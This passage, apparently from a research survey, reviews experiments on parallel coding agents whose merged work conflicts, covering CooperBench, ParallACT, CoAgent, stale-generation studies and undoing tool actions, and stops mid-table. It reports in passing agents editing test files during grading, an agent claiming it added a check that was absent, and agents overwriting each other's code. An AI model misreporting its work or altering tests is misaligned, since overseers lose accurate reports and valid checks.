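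Each change works alone. Without A's cache, the service always reads the current price from the database, and without B's function, every update goes through the function that A changed. Git merges the two changes cleanly, but the combined program can return an old price:

| Step | Action | Price in database | Price in cache | Price returned |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Read the price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
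| 2 | Change it to 80 with B's function | 80 | 100 | none |
| 3 | Read the price again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

With A's cache, every price update must also clear the cached copy. B couldn't follow this rule because it didn't exist in the version B was editing.

To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues run the same tests on A's patch alone, on B's patch alone, and on both together. If F_A, F_B and F_AB are the sets of tests that fail in these three cases, the interference count is

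Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|,

the number of tests that fail with both patches but pass with each one alone. Suppose that A's patch alone fails test 2, B's patch alone fails nothing, and the merged program fails tests 2, 4 and 5. The count is then 2, because test 2 was already failing. Tests 4 and 5 may both detect the same defect, so Δ counts failing tests and not separate bugs. Xia and colleagues include a pair in this analysis only if each patch passes the tests for its own task.

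In the first set of experiments, the researchers added four small helper functions to Django, a popular Python framework for building websites. An agent had to write functions that called all four, while a scripted patch changed between zero and four of them by renaming them, adding a required argument or changing their return type. For renames and new arguments, the number of failures equaled the number of changed helpers in every trial. A message of about 130 tokens describing the change reduced the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04 across all three kinds of change. These results confirm that the measure works, but the task gave the agent almost no way to avoid a failure.

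The second set came from 685 merged pull requests in Django's history, from which Xia and colleagues formed 4,262 pairs that edited a common source file. They kept 417 pairs in which both human changes could start from the same commit, merge cleanly there and pass the relevant tests. An agent then solved each task from its description without seeing the human solution or the other agent's work. The researchers ran every pair with two harnesses, for a total of 834 runs. Only one run had any interference, and it involved a single test.

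**Constructed tasks on real code.** For the third set, the researchers applied the same three kinds of scripted change to each of 12 Django helper functions. GPT-5.5 attempted each of the resulting 36 tasks three times. In one task, the scripted patch renamed `phone2numeric`, which converts letters in a phone number to digits, while the agent was asked to write a new function that removed spaces and hyphens before calling that helper. The agent used the old name, so its function worked alone but crashed after a clean merge. Interference occurred in 105 of the 108 runs (97%).

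When the agent received a message describing the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) succeeded. Among the runs that merged without a textual conflict, 93% succeeded. In some of the runs that did conflict, the agent had learned that a helper would need a new argument and edited the helper itself, which clashed with the scripted patch. Such a conflict is still a failure, but git reports it, whereas the original failure appeared only when the merged code ran. A program generated the messages from the scripted change, so they were complete and accurate. Agents writing to each other during their work don't have that advantage.

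### How a grading error created false conflicts

Xia and colleagues' first results for the real pull requests had shown much more interference, but they then found two mistakes in their grading. First, they had tested each patch alone with only its own task's tests, but had tested the merged program with both tasks' tests. If B's patch broke a test for A's task, the failure would have shown up for the first time after the merge and looked like a conflict between the patches, even though B's patch alone caused it.

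Second, some agents had edited the test files, which could keep the researchers' own tests from applying in the same way each time. When Xia and colleagues discarded these edits and ran the full set of tests in all three cases, nearly all of the apparent interference disappeared.

The correction matters for other experiments too. If a study counts every failed test after a merge as a coordination failure, it also counts individual agents' ordinary mistakes, which better coordination wouldn't fix.

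### Why 1 in 834 and 105 in 108 are both correct

The two rates differ because of the tasks, not because one experiment used a weaker model. GPT-5.5 failed nearly all of the constructed tasks but had no interference in 72 runs on the most closely connected pairs from Django's history.

Django's maintainers had reviewed and merged every change in that history, so the tasks came from work that had already been made to fit together. In one pair, the first change gave a function a new signature, and the second added code that called the function. The changes worked together because the new signature still accepted the old kind of call. Agents that solve the same tasks are likely to make compatible changes too. Xia and colleagues also discarded pairs whose human changes conflicted textually, which removed more potential conflicts. The rate of 1 in 834 is therefore probably too low for unreviewed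 work, although each pair shared a source file and so was more closely related than most.

The constructed tasks have the opposite bias. Every scripted patch broke an interface, and every agent had to use that interface. The 97% approximates the probability of failure once such a collision exists, but it doesn't measure how often one agent makes a breaking change to something another agent needs.

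Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) also had to construct the conflicts in *BulkPR-Bench*, because a project's history contains only the combinations of changes that maintainers tried and can't show what would have happened with others. They wrote 581 new pull requests for 18 real repositories, including some that conflicted, depended on each other or duplicated each other. Models then had to choose which to merge and in what order. Only 8 of 324 runs merged the largest safe set without a mistake, and the models identified between 35% and 58% of the most important relations, weighted by how much damage missing them could cause. An orchestrator that combines its subagents' branches faces a similar task, but Xiong and colleagues say that their mix of relations doesn't reflect how often each occurs naturally.

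Even a low rate of interference between pairs can matter when many agents work at once. Twenty subagents form 190 pairs. If each pair had an independent 1 in 834 chance of interfering, the chance of at least one failure would be about 20%. At 1 in 100, it would be about 85%. Real pairs are not independent, since one changed interface can break several agents' work, but an orchestrator should still test the combined program even if conflicts between any two agents are rare.

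These rates can't be applied directly to subagents. Many of the pull requests probably came from separate users who had no common plan, whereas an orchestrator can give its subagents different files and a shared starting commit, which should make conflicts less common. But subagents often work on closely connected parts of one feature at the same time, which should make conflicts more common. To measure how often subagents conflict in ordinary use, researchers would need logs from before a pull request exists, with each subagent's starting commit and its patch before any repairs.

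## Experiments with two coding agents that can talk to each other

Public repositories contain agents' finished changes but not what the agents knew about each other while they worked. Researchers can control what the agents know by running them themselves. CooperBench and ParallACT, two large benchmarks, gave two coding agents different tasks in the same repository, let them exchange messages in some trials, and tested the combined code against both tasks.

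### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) was the first large test of this kind. The researchers started from real changes to 12 open-source libraries and wrote related features that a team might want at the same time. Pairing these 199 features gave 652 tasks. In one pair, both features change the code that saves an image, and one of them adds a backup. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. Every pair can be completed, since the researchers also wrote joint solutions that pass all the tests, but the separate reference solutions conflict in 77.3% of the pairs.

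Each agent works in its own container and sees only its own feature description. When one agent sends a message, the harness adds it to the other's prompt at the next step. After both finish, an evaluator tries an ordinary git merge. If the result doesn't pass, the evaluator tries a "union" merge, which keeps both agents' lines wherever they conflict, and then tries a small model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. A task counts as a success only if the merged code passes both features' tests. For comparison, the researchers gave both features to a single agent.

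| Model | One agent with both features | Two agents with messages |
| :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

All five models did worse in pairs than alone, and the success rates of the three strongest fell by at least two fifths. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. This is partly unavoidable, because a pair can't do much worse on tasks that a single agent nearly always fails.

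### Fewer conflicts but no more successes

Khatua and colleagues repeated the paired runs without messages. The results for GPT-5 show what the messages achieved:

| Merge methods the evaluator could use | Joint success without messages | Joint success with messages |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Ordinary git merge | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| The same, then a union merge | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| The same, then the small model | 27.9% | 27.9% |

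With an ordinary merge alone, messages raised joint success by almost half. The union merge removed this advantage, evidently because most of the conflicts that the agents avoided by talking could also be resolved by keeping both sets of lines, such as two new functions in the same place. Across the five models, joint success averaged 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them, although the agents spent up to 20% of their steps on communication.

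Some messages prevented conflicts better than others. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, the pair had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths. But agents can agree on who will edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one run, two agents divided a file correctly and still failed because they had never discussed which parameter values to use.

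Khatua and colleagues had already revised the agents' prompt several times after reading failed runs. Under early versions, many agents didn't contact each other until they had started writing code. Once the prompt explained that they were on separate branches that would later be merged, most coordinated while planning. Requiring exact file paths and line ranges reduced overlapping edits, as did banning placeholder comments that mark where the other agent's code should go, because those comments caused conflicts. The researchers give no figures for the effects of these changes. The success rates above come from the final prompt, so they include any improvement from the changes.

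The researchers read 50 failed runs to find the causes of the remaining failures. They attributed 42% to wrong expectations, where an agent had been told what its partner was doing but wrote code as if the partner were not doing it. Broken commitments accounted for 32%. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had, but the merged code didn't contain the check. The other 26% were communication failures, such as an agent never answering its partner's direct question.

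Assigning these classes takes judgement, and one exchange can fit more than one of them. In an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), agent A warned agent B that adding both a section header and A's new data type would cause a merge conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including the header, A's type and its own. Stanford HAI describes this as B ignoring the warning, but B's plan could have worked if A had then left the section alone.

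### Newer models and errors in the benchmark

The agents in the original experiment couldn't see each other's branches, so they couldn't check a partner's claims. In *docs*, ProKil (2026), one of the benchmark's developers, tested the newer GPT-5.5 on 50 of the pairs with and without this restriction. Two agents succeeded on 26% of the pairs when they could only exchange messages, and on 56% when they could also fetch each other's branches through git. A single agent implementing both features succeeded on 48%.

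The last two results changed places on the full benchmark, where CooperBench (2026) reported that one agent succeeded on 56% of the tasks and two agents with shared git on 51%. Even for the same 50 pairs, the same report puts the single agent slightly ahead, with 54% against 50%. Differences of two or three pairs can therefore come from chance, but the 26% for messages alone is too far below the other results to be due to chance. It is also no better than GPT-5's 28% on the full benchmark, though the harness and the set of tasks were different.

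Access to the other agent's branch also caused problems. In 32% of the pairs, both agents submitted identical code, which CooperBench attributes to each agent pulling the other's work until only one of the two features was left. In one of ProKil's trial runs, by contrast, two agents fetched each other's branches but submitted their own work without merging. They merged only after ProKil rewrote the prompt to require merging and list the exact commands.

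"Lead and member" teams succeeded on 61% of the full benchmark. In these teams, one agent has to integrate both features before submitting, and the agents share a task list and a folder. In another CooperBench (2026) comparison, the team outperformed a single agent by two percentage points, which is within the noise.

Dividing the work also saved little time. The median task took 3 minutes 50 seconds with one agent and 3 minutes 26 seconds with two agents sharing git, and the single agents ran on a busier machine. Lead-and-member teams took 4 minutes 23 seconds, longer than one agent alone, because the lead kept working for about two minutes after its partner had finished.

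Errors in CooperBench itself caused some of the agents' failures. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and found that in 183 of the 652 pairs, the tests require something that the task description omits, contradicts or leaves ambiguous. For example, one description names a parameter `compress`, while the tests call it `compression`. Without these pairs, GPT-5.5's scores rise to 66% for one agent, 59% for two agents with shared git, and 74% for lead-and-member teams. The errors lowered all three scores but did not cause the gap between one agent and two peers.

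Du and colleagues did the audit while testing their own system, Relic, on the same benchmark, so they had a stake in which pairs were excluded. Relic lets agents propose working rules, such as a review before any interface change, and the harness enforces them. On 47 pairs with Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent succeeded on 26, two ordinary peers on 13, and two peers under Relic on 28. Relic's lead of two pairs over the single agent could easily be chance. Its lead over ordinary peers is much larger, but doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because Relic also selects the agents' next actions, requires them to review each other's work, and tests the merged code.

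### ParallACT: requests that meet in the same code

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, study a less cooperative situation, in which two developers who don't know about each other each send a request to their own agent. Their benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requests from 11 repositories. One request in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing set of real programming tasks. The researchers wrote the other request themselves for 27 pairs. For the remaining 128, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote it and the researchers reviewed it by hand.

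In 85 of the pairs, which they call contradictory, a joint solution exists but the obvious separate solutions collide. One pair concerns a function in Ansible, a tool for managing servers, that checks whether a piece of text is a valid variable name:

1. Request A is to reject accented letters and reserved words such as `True`. A's agent replaces the body of the function.
2. Request B is to add an option that accepts dotted names such as `foo.bar`. B's agent adds the option to the old body.
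3. Each version passes its own tests, but git reports a conflict when it merges them.
4. A correct joint version keeps B's option and applies A's stricter rules to each part of the dotted name.

The other 70 pairs are complementary, meaning that one request produces something the other uses. In a security scanner called Vuls, one agent has to identify a type of network switch, and the other has to choose software labels based on that identification. When the second agent didn't know about the first, it duplicated the first agent's work by writing its own identification code, and the two versions conflicted. When Claude Opus 4.8 agents knew about each other, their combined code passed, even without messages.

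Mediratta and colleagues kept a contradictory pair only if the two reference solutions each worked alone but failed when combined mechanically. They kept a complementary pair only if neither solution passed the integration test without the other. Like the constructed tasks in STALE, ParallACT therefore measures what agents do when their work conflicts, not how often it conflicts.

The researchers tested seven combinations of harness and model. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code on 85 of the 155 tasks, 50 contradictory and 35 complementary. The other six each paired Claude Code or Codex with one of three open-weight models (GLM 5.3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash Next) and ran on all 155 tasks.

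Parallel agents edited separate copies of the code. The evaluator combined their changes in three ways: by applying both sets of edits, by running a git merge, and by using the small merge model from CooperBench. A run counted as a success if any combined version passed all the tests. This scoring is generous, since a real orchestrator would have to identify the working version itself.

### One agent, a hand-off or two at once

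The table shows joint success in per cent. The open-weight columns are averages over the six combinations, and the ranges cover four ways of exchanging messages.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58 | 77 | 46 | 59 |
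| One hand-off, A then B | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| Two turns each, alternating | 50 | 80 | 52 | 70 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Parallel, aware but without messages | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| Parallel with messages | 20–32 | 63–77 | 23–28 | 61–66 |
| Parallel with messages and the other's request | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

On contradictory tasks, the unaware Opus agents mostly did their own work correctly. A's changes passed A's tests in 68% of runs, and B's passed B's tests in 92%. Joint success was only 16%. It would have been about 63%, almost the same as for a single agent, if these successes had been independent and combining the changes had never caused a problem.

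Letting the agents run the tests made this clearer. Each parallel agent then passed its own tests 98% of the time, but the two succeeded jointly only 38% of the time. A single agent given both requests and the tests succeeded 98% of the time, up from 62% without the tests. This improvement also suggests that some requests left out details that the tests required, much as Du and colleagues found for CooperBench.

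In 58% of the failures on contradictory tasks among parallel Opus agents, both halves worked separately but no combination of them did, and git reported a textual conflict in nearly all of these cases. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the changes merged cleanly but conflicted semantically, disagreeing about a name, a function's arguments or the form of some data.

In the hand-off, B's agent starts from A's finished code. On contradictory tasks, this raised joint success for Opus from 16% to 54% and used about the same number of tokens as running both agents at once. With the open-weight models, a hand-off did as well as a single agent. The results support Yan's argument for running agents in sequence. The order can matter, though, since the open-weight average on contradictory tasks fell from 60% to 46% when B went first.

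Giving each agent a second turn used about 60% more tokens with Opus on contradictory tasks and brought no clear improvement.

### What the orchestrator's 58% shows

The orchestrator's result would be evidence that parallel subagents can avoid most collisions only if the orchestrator ran them in parallel, and Mediratta and colleagues don't report whether it did. In the prompt, printed in an appendix, they instructed the orchestrator to give each request to a separate subagent and write no code itself, but they let it run the subagents "concurrently or one after the other".

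If the orchestrator ran the subagents in turn, the 58% is essentially another hand-off result, close to the 54% in the table. If it ran them at the same time, the result is much more interesting, because it would mean that an orchestrator that has read both requests can prevent most collisions through its delegation messages. The 58% isn't usable as evidence about parallel subagents until somebody checks the logs to see which it did.

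With the open-weight models, orchestrators did clearly worse than single agents on both kinds of task. On contradictory tasks, they reportedly used an average of only 0.66 times as many tokens as a single agent, and 0.26 times as many in one combination. These figures seem too low for three agents, so the harnesses may not have counted all of the subagents' tokens.

### Why messages helped so little

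Just telling the agents that another agent was working in the repository made no significant difference for Opus, and no difference on average for the open-weight models on contradictory tasks. Messages, which the agents exchanged through either a shared file or separate inboxes, helped slightly more. The prompt either let the agents write whenever they liked or told them to use messages as checkpoints, sharing a plan before they started and reporting each significant change.

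For Opus on contradictory tasks, inboxes with checkpoints did best, at 32%. This was significantly better than no awareness (p = 0.04), but some of the lead may be luck, because it was the best of several arrangements tested on only 50 tasks. The combination used 2.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. On the larger open-weight sample, messages produced a small but more reliable gain.

Agents had to run a command to check for messages. Most Opus agents sent their first message before editing anything, but recipients left about a third of the messages unread. Before making their first edit, recipients read only 21% of the messages on contradictory tasks and 23% on complementary ones. More than a quarter of the messages arrived after the recipient had finished.

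Mediratta and colleagues trace this to the agents checking mainly at the start and end of a turn. At the start, the other agent had often not written anything yet. By the end, the recipient had built its solution and would have had to redo it. In STALE, by contrast, the message described a finished change completely and accurately, and most agents that received it succeeded.

Delivering messages automatically would solve part of the problem, but CooperBench's harness already did that, and joint success still didn't improve. However, its agents used older models, which often sent vague or repetitive messages. The Opus agents discussed the shared code in 88% of contradictory runs and reached a concrete agreement in 59%, based on a model's labels of the conversations.

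On contradictory tasks, however, 61% of the runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those runs succeeded. Some agents agreed on a design for a function and then both wrote it. Their versions sometimes differed only in variable names, quotation marks or import order, but git still reported a conflict. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code.

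The checkpoint instructions show the same limit. With them, the agents reached an agreement in 72% of contradictory runs, up from 46%, but joint success with the shared file rose only from 20% to 22%.

### Agreeing on who writes the contested code

In another arrangement, each agent received the other's request word for word. The prompt also stated that their changes would be merged and that both requests had to work afterwards, and gave them a command that waits up to 90 seconds for a message. Joint success for Opus on contradictory tasks was 56%, compared with 32% in the best arrangement without this information.

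The conversations also changed. In 85% of them, the agents named one agent as the owner of the contested code, and only the owner was allowed to change it. Merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one.

The difference between 61% and 29% is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages imply that about 41 of the 48 conversations named an owner and seven didn't, and that two of those seven succeeded. The agents also chose whether to name an owner, and may have found that easier on easier tasks. The fall in conflicts is more convincing because it is large and easy to explain, since two agents can't make conflicting edits to code that only one of them changes. But the experiment added the other agent's request, the explanation of the merge and the waiting command together, so it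 can't show how much each contributed.

In 15% of the conversations, ownership led one agent to implement both requests and the other to withdraw, which removed the reason for having two agents. On contradictory tasks, the two-agent arrangement used 2.7 times as many tokens as a single agent and was no more successful than a hand-off.

Mediratta and colleagues regard this arrangement as unrealistic for large organisations, where nobody can show every agent every request. An orchestrator is better placed to do this because it already has all the parts of the job. It can describe each subagent's task to the others and name the owner of any shared code before the work starts. The agents in ParallACT had to negotiate these matters while they worked, instead of following boundaries set by a planner.

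### Edit history made agents overwrite more

In the hand-off experiments, the second agent always saw the current files. In some runs, it could also read the git history to see what the first agent had changed. Mediratta and colleagues expected the history to help agents preserve each other's work, but it made them worse at doing so.

They counted a hand-off as an overwrite if the second agent removed at least half of the lines that the first had just added. Access to the history raised the share of hand-offs that were overwrites from 15% to 30%. They also counted "redos", in which one agent removed the other's lines and the other put them back, in runs where the agents took two turns each. Redos rose from 15% to 39% of those runs.

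The transcripts suggest that the history made a difference because it showed agents that another agent had recently made the earlier changes. Agents that saw this often compared the changes with their own request, concluded that they were a failed attempt at it, and replaced them. Agents without the history sometimes treated the changes as part of how the program already worked and built on them. The history also made it easier for an agent to restore its own earlier version of the code, which took a single git command.

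The prompt probably contributed to this mistake. It told the second agent that another agent had already worked in the repository, but not that the other agent had been working on a different request. An agent that sees unfamiliar changes and knows of only one request may reasonably assume that the changes were meant to fulfil it. Stating the purpose of the earlier work might have prevented many of the overwrites, but the researchers didn't test this.

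In hand-offs with an overwrite, the first agent's request passed its tests in only 37% of runs, compared with 73% in hand-offs without one. Removing lines doesn't always destroy a feature, since a correct joint solution may have to rewrite them. The history had a smaller effect on joint success. On contradictory tasks, joint success fell from 54% to 50% for Opus, which could be chance, and from 60% to 53% for the open-weight models.

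### More than two agents

ParallACT has only pairs of agents, but Khatua and colleagues also ran a small test with larger groups on 46 tasks. Joint success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks must have been unusually easy, since no model working in pairs succeeded on more than 28% of the full benchmark.

If each added agent brought another feature that had to work, the success rate would fall somewhat even without interference between agents. If the features succeeded independently, a rate of 68.6% for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that larger groups of agents also collided more often. All 46 tasks came from only three groups of related features, so the size of the drop may not apply to other code.

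## Experiments with locks and transactions

Messages between agents help only if the recipients read and act on them. A harness can instead enforce coordination by making an agent wait, rejecting its work, or adding a notice to its context. Lyu and colleagues compared these methods on the same tasks, and Khan measured how often locking and snapshot isolation prevent work based on outdated information.

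### How CoAgent works

Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, a system that sits between the agents and their tools, so every read and write passes through it. It relies on an agent's ability to judge whether a change matters to its plan and to repair its own work, which a database transaction cannot do.

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order. The run has to end as if they had worked one at a time in that order.
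2. When an agent reads an item, CoAgent returns the value left by the agents before it in the order and hides changes by the agents after it.
3. When an agent writes, the change takes effect at once. The tool first saves whatever it would need to reverse the change. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first makes a copy.
4. If the write changes something that an agent further down the order has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to that agent's context before its next step. The agent decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
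5. If an agent further down the order has already changed the same item, CoAgent reverses that change, applies the new write, and then reapplies the change it reversed. It skips this when the existing change replaces the whole value anyway.
6. Some actions have no inverse, such as sending an email or making a payment. CoAgent refuses them until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

In the Kubernetes example, the agent that repairs the faulty images comes before the agent that creates the canary. Under this order, the first agent was right to miss the canary in its search, because the canary shouldn't have existed yet. The only error was that the second agent copied the faulty image. CoAgent notified the second agent when the repair changed that image, and the agent corrected one setting of the canary within 6.4 seconds of the repair. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer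 than without coordination, and used 1.20 times as many tokens as a serial run.

Notices would not be enough without the fixed order. Suppose x and y both start at 8, agent A has to set x to half of y, and agent B has to set y to half of x. Both read 8 and write 4. If each gets a notice of the other's change, both halve their values again, which produces two more notices, and they never stop. With A first in the order, only B gets a notice. B then sets y to 2, half of the new x, and the run ends with the same result as if A had finished before B started.

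### The test on ten pairs of tasks

Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks from WorkBench and five cloud-repair tasks from AIOpsLab, and wrote a conflicting task for each. They ran every pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model. A trial passed if its final state could have resulted from running the two agents one after the other.

| Method | Speed relative to serial | Tokens relative to serial | Problems |
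| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No coordination | about 1.5× | about 1× | 87% of trials failed |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | substantially higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 aborts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | An agent misjudged a notice in 5 of 100 trials |

Only 13% of trials passed without coordination. Far more passed with either locking or optimistic control, but both methods lost nearly all of the time saved by running in parallel. CoAgent kept most of that time saving, and its pass rate was within about 5% of the serial rate.

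The researchers chose only pairs that would conflict, so the 13% doesn't measure how often uncoordinated agents succeed in ordinary use. Each trial also had only two agents. In a larger group, one change could set off a chain of repairs.

The comparison also puts the classical methods at a disadvantage. When locking or optimistic control aborted an agent, it restarted from the beginning without learning what had changed. CoAgent's agents kept their work and received the new value. Some of CoAgent's advantage may therefore come from telling agents the new value, which an optimistic method could also do.

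### Work based on outdated readings

Khan studied an anomaly labelled A1, or stale generation. It occurs when an agent reads a shared value, another agent replaces it with a different one while the first is still generating its response, and the first then finishes without taking the change into account. In symbols, A1 requires

A's read time < B's write time < A's finish time,

and the value A read must differ from the value B wrote. The lost update in the settings file is one case. Another is the agent that booked a flight for the old travel date.

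Khan ran 900 sessions with GPT-4o, 100 for each combination of three workloads and three methods. In the first workload, an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either changes it. In the second, an executor carries out a planner's plan. In the third, a reporter writes a support ticket, a triager sets its priority, and an engineer resolves it. The table shows the share of sessions with stale generation.

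| Workload | No control | Locking | Snapshot isolation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Edit and review | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan and execute | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ticket triage | 33% | 0% | 3% |

Locking achieved its 0% anomaly rates by silently dropping any operation that conflicted with another. In the edit-and-review sessions, both locking and snapshot isolation dropped the reviewer's change every time. The model had already generated the review, so the user paid for work that never reached the document. A system that refused every write would also score 0%, so the anomaly rate is a poor measure of joint success.

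The 3% under snapshot isolation came from three sessions in which the triager read the first version of a ticket and handed the case on without changing any shared value, although the reporter had meanwhile revised the ticket. Khan's version of snapshot isolation checks an operation only if it writes something, so it did not catch the triager's outdated decisions. Checking the reads of operations that write nothing would catch them. This matters a great deal for subagents, because a research or review subagent may only read files and then influence the other agents through its report.

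Like the pairs in the CoAgent test, these workloads don't show how common the problem is. Khan also looked for stale generation in 600 of the traces Cemri and Pan collected and found none, mostly because few of those systems let agents read and change the same data. In sessions modelled on published examples for developers, stale generation occurred in 90 of 100 runs with a shared workspace and in none of 500 runs without one.

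### Why the two studies judge locking differently

Khan recommends locking where wasting model output is worse than losing a contribution to a contested item. Lyu and colleagues found that locking removed almost all the benefit of running agents together. The two conclusions are compatible because the studies measured different losses.

Khan mainly measured cost in tokens and money. Locking raised this cost substantially only in the triage sessions, where it more than doubled it with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Waiting for a lock uses no tokens, and neither does an operation that the system drops and no agent repeats. Locking looks worse when measured by time. With Claude, the median triage session took 21.4 seconds with locking and 10.5 seconds without it.

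Lyu and colleagues measured time and required both agents to finish their tasks correctly. The measured time therefore included any time an agent spent blocked and any work it lost by restarting after a deadlock. This measure is more relevant to parallel subagents because an orchestrator usually needs every subagent's part of the job.

Aborts also used fewer extra tokens in Khan's experiments, because each repeated only one short step. In a further test of 155 sessions with GPT-4o-mini and up to 16 agents, optimistic checking increased token use by about 1.08 times the abort rate, or about 11% at an abort rate of 10%. In the CoAgent test, where an aborted agent had to repeat its whole task, token use rose by 83%.

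### Whether agents judge notices correctly

CoAgent guarantees a correct result only if agents recognise which notices matter and make the right repairs. Agents made misjudgements in 5 of 100 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The risk also grows with the number of notices. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each notice, it would have a 40% chance of misjudging at least one out of ten. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, but they didn't repeat the ten-pair test with one.

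However, many conflicts are harmless. Khan took stale readings from recorded sessions and asked the same agents to decide again with the current values. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33. The editor's changed in none of 100, because its text did not depend on what it had read. Aborting the editor each time would have discarded 100 correct pieces of work. This supports letting the agent decide, as CoAgent does, provided that it decides well.

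Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested newer models on a simpler version of this decision. An agent had to answer a question from a set of files, at least one of which contained an altered fact. As soon as the agent had read the altered text, the harness restored the original. The researchers varied how the agent learned of the change, using 40 questions per model. The table shows how often the agent's answer matched the restored files.

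| What the harness did | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Nothing | 50% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Reported that the file had changed | 65% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| Required the agent to view the old and new text | 90% | 77.5% | 95% |
| Updated the old text in the context, or removed it and required a new read | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A bare alert helped mainly when the agent reopened the file. In the GLM runs, agents that reopened it after an alert were right in 17 of 18 cases, and those that didn't were right in 6 of 22. Updating the context also used fewer tokens than showing the differences, which often required repeated tool calls.

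CoAgent's notice is more informative than the bare alert because it contains the new value. But the agents in this experiment only had to answer a question, whereas CoAgent's agents may also have to repair changes they have already made. Liu, Fang and Qian acknowledge that replacing old text in the context doesn't correct a plan or summary the agent has already based on it.

### Whether actions can be undone

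CoAgent also assumes that almost every write has an inverse. This held in a separate test by Lyu and colleagues, in which one agent built tools for another on demand across 71 cloud-operations tasks. All 12 of the resulting tools that change the system had a working inverse. Kubernetes makes this fairly easy, since reapplying an earlier configuration usually reverses a change.

Actions taken with other tools are harder to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) catalogues 536 tools that agents can use, of which 203 change something. It labels 115 of the 203 as irreversible, often because the tool sends information to other people. The labels are drafts, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of the catalogue's ratings with AI assistance, his ratings matched only 75, and most of the others marked the action as harder to undo. The count also doesn't measure how often agents use each kind of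 tool. Still, it suggests that CoAgent would have to hold back many actions outside a cluster or code repository, and agents that wait for each other like this gain little from running in parallel.

Undoing a change can also destroy someone else's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. The harness undid the agent's edit by restoring a copy saved before it, which erased the other writer's change in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the other writer had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person. In a database test, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would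 have reported a successful recovery.

CoAgent avoids this problem among its own agents because it records every write and reapplies the ones that should be kept. It can't do this for changes that a person or another program makes to the file without going through CoAgent.

A change may also influence other agents before it is reversed. Khan tested this with a planner, an executor that acted on the plan, and a supervisor that could withdraw the plan, and did so in 120 of 600 sessions. Without a safeguard, the executor's result remained in place every time. A system that tracked which work depended on the plan removed the result in all 120 sessions. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), few agent systems keep the records needed for this kind of repair.

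File edits in a repository are among the easiest actions to reverse, but CoAgent also needs information about what each tool reads and writes, which is harder to provide for coding agents. A coding agent may run a test suite or search command that opens hundreds of files, so CoAgent doesn't let agents use an ordinary command line. None of the ten pairs of tasks involved a code repository.

### Rejecting one write in a code repository

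*Aegis OS* (2026) reports a small test in which Claude Code, Codex and a third agent edited the same Rust file. When they wrote directly to it, the last agent overwrote the others' changes, and only one of three features survived. In a related test, agents changed the same function in conflicting ways. A check before each commit detected the conflict in all ten trials and rejected the second change. The check can therefore prevent a lost update between current coding tools, but the trials don't show whether the agents then finish the job.

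Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, tested their system, STORM, on complete repositories. A manager assigns different files to several agents that share one working copy. Each file has a version number that increases with every change. STORM accepts an agent's write only if the version number of every file the agent has read is unchanged since the agent read it.

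If the check fails, STORM rejects only that write and returns the file's current content, the differences, and a list of other files that have changed. This shows the agent the conflict and gives it information it can act on, which Yang and colleagues later called for in agent tools. The agent keeps its context and tries again, and STORM briefly reserves the file for it so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's attempts. Agents also add code comments explaining the purpose of their changes.

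The main experiment used 16 Python libraries from which the benchmark's designers had removed the function bodies. Up to four agents had to write them again. The table shows the average share of tests passed per library.

| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
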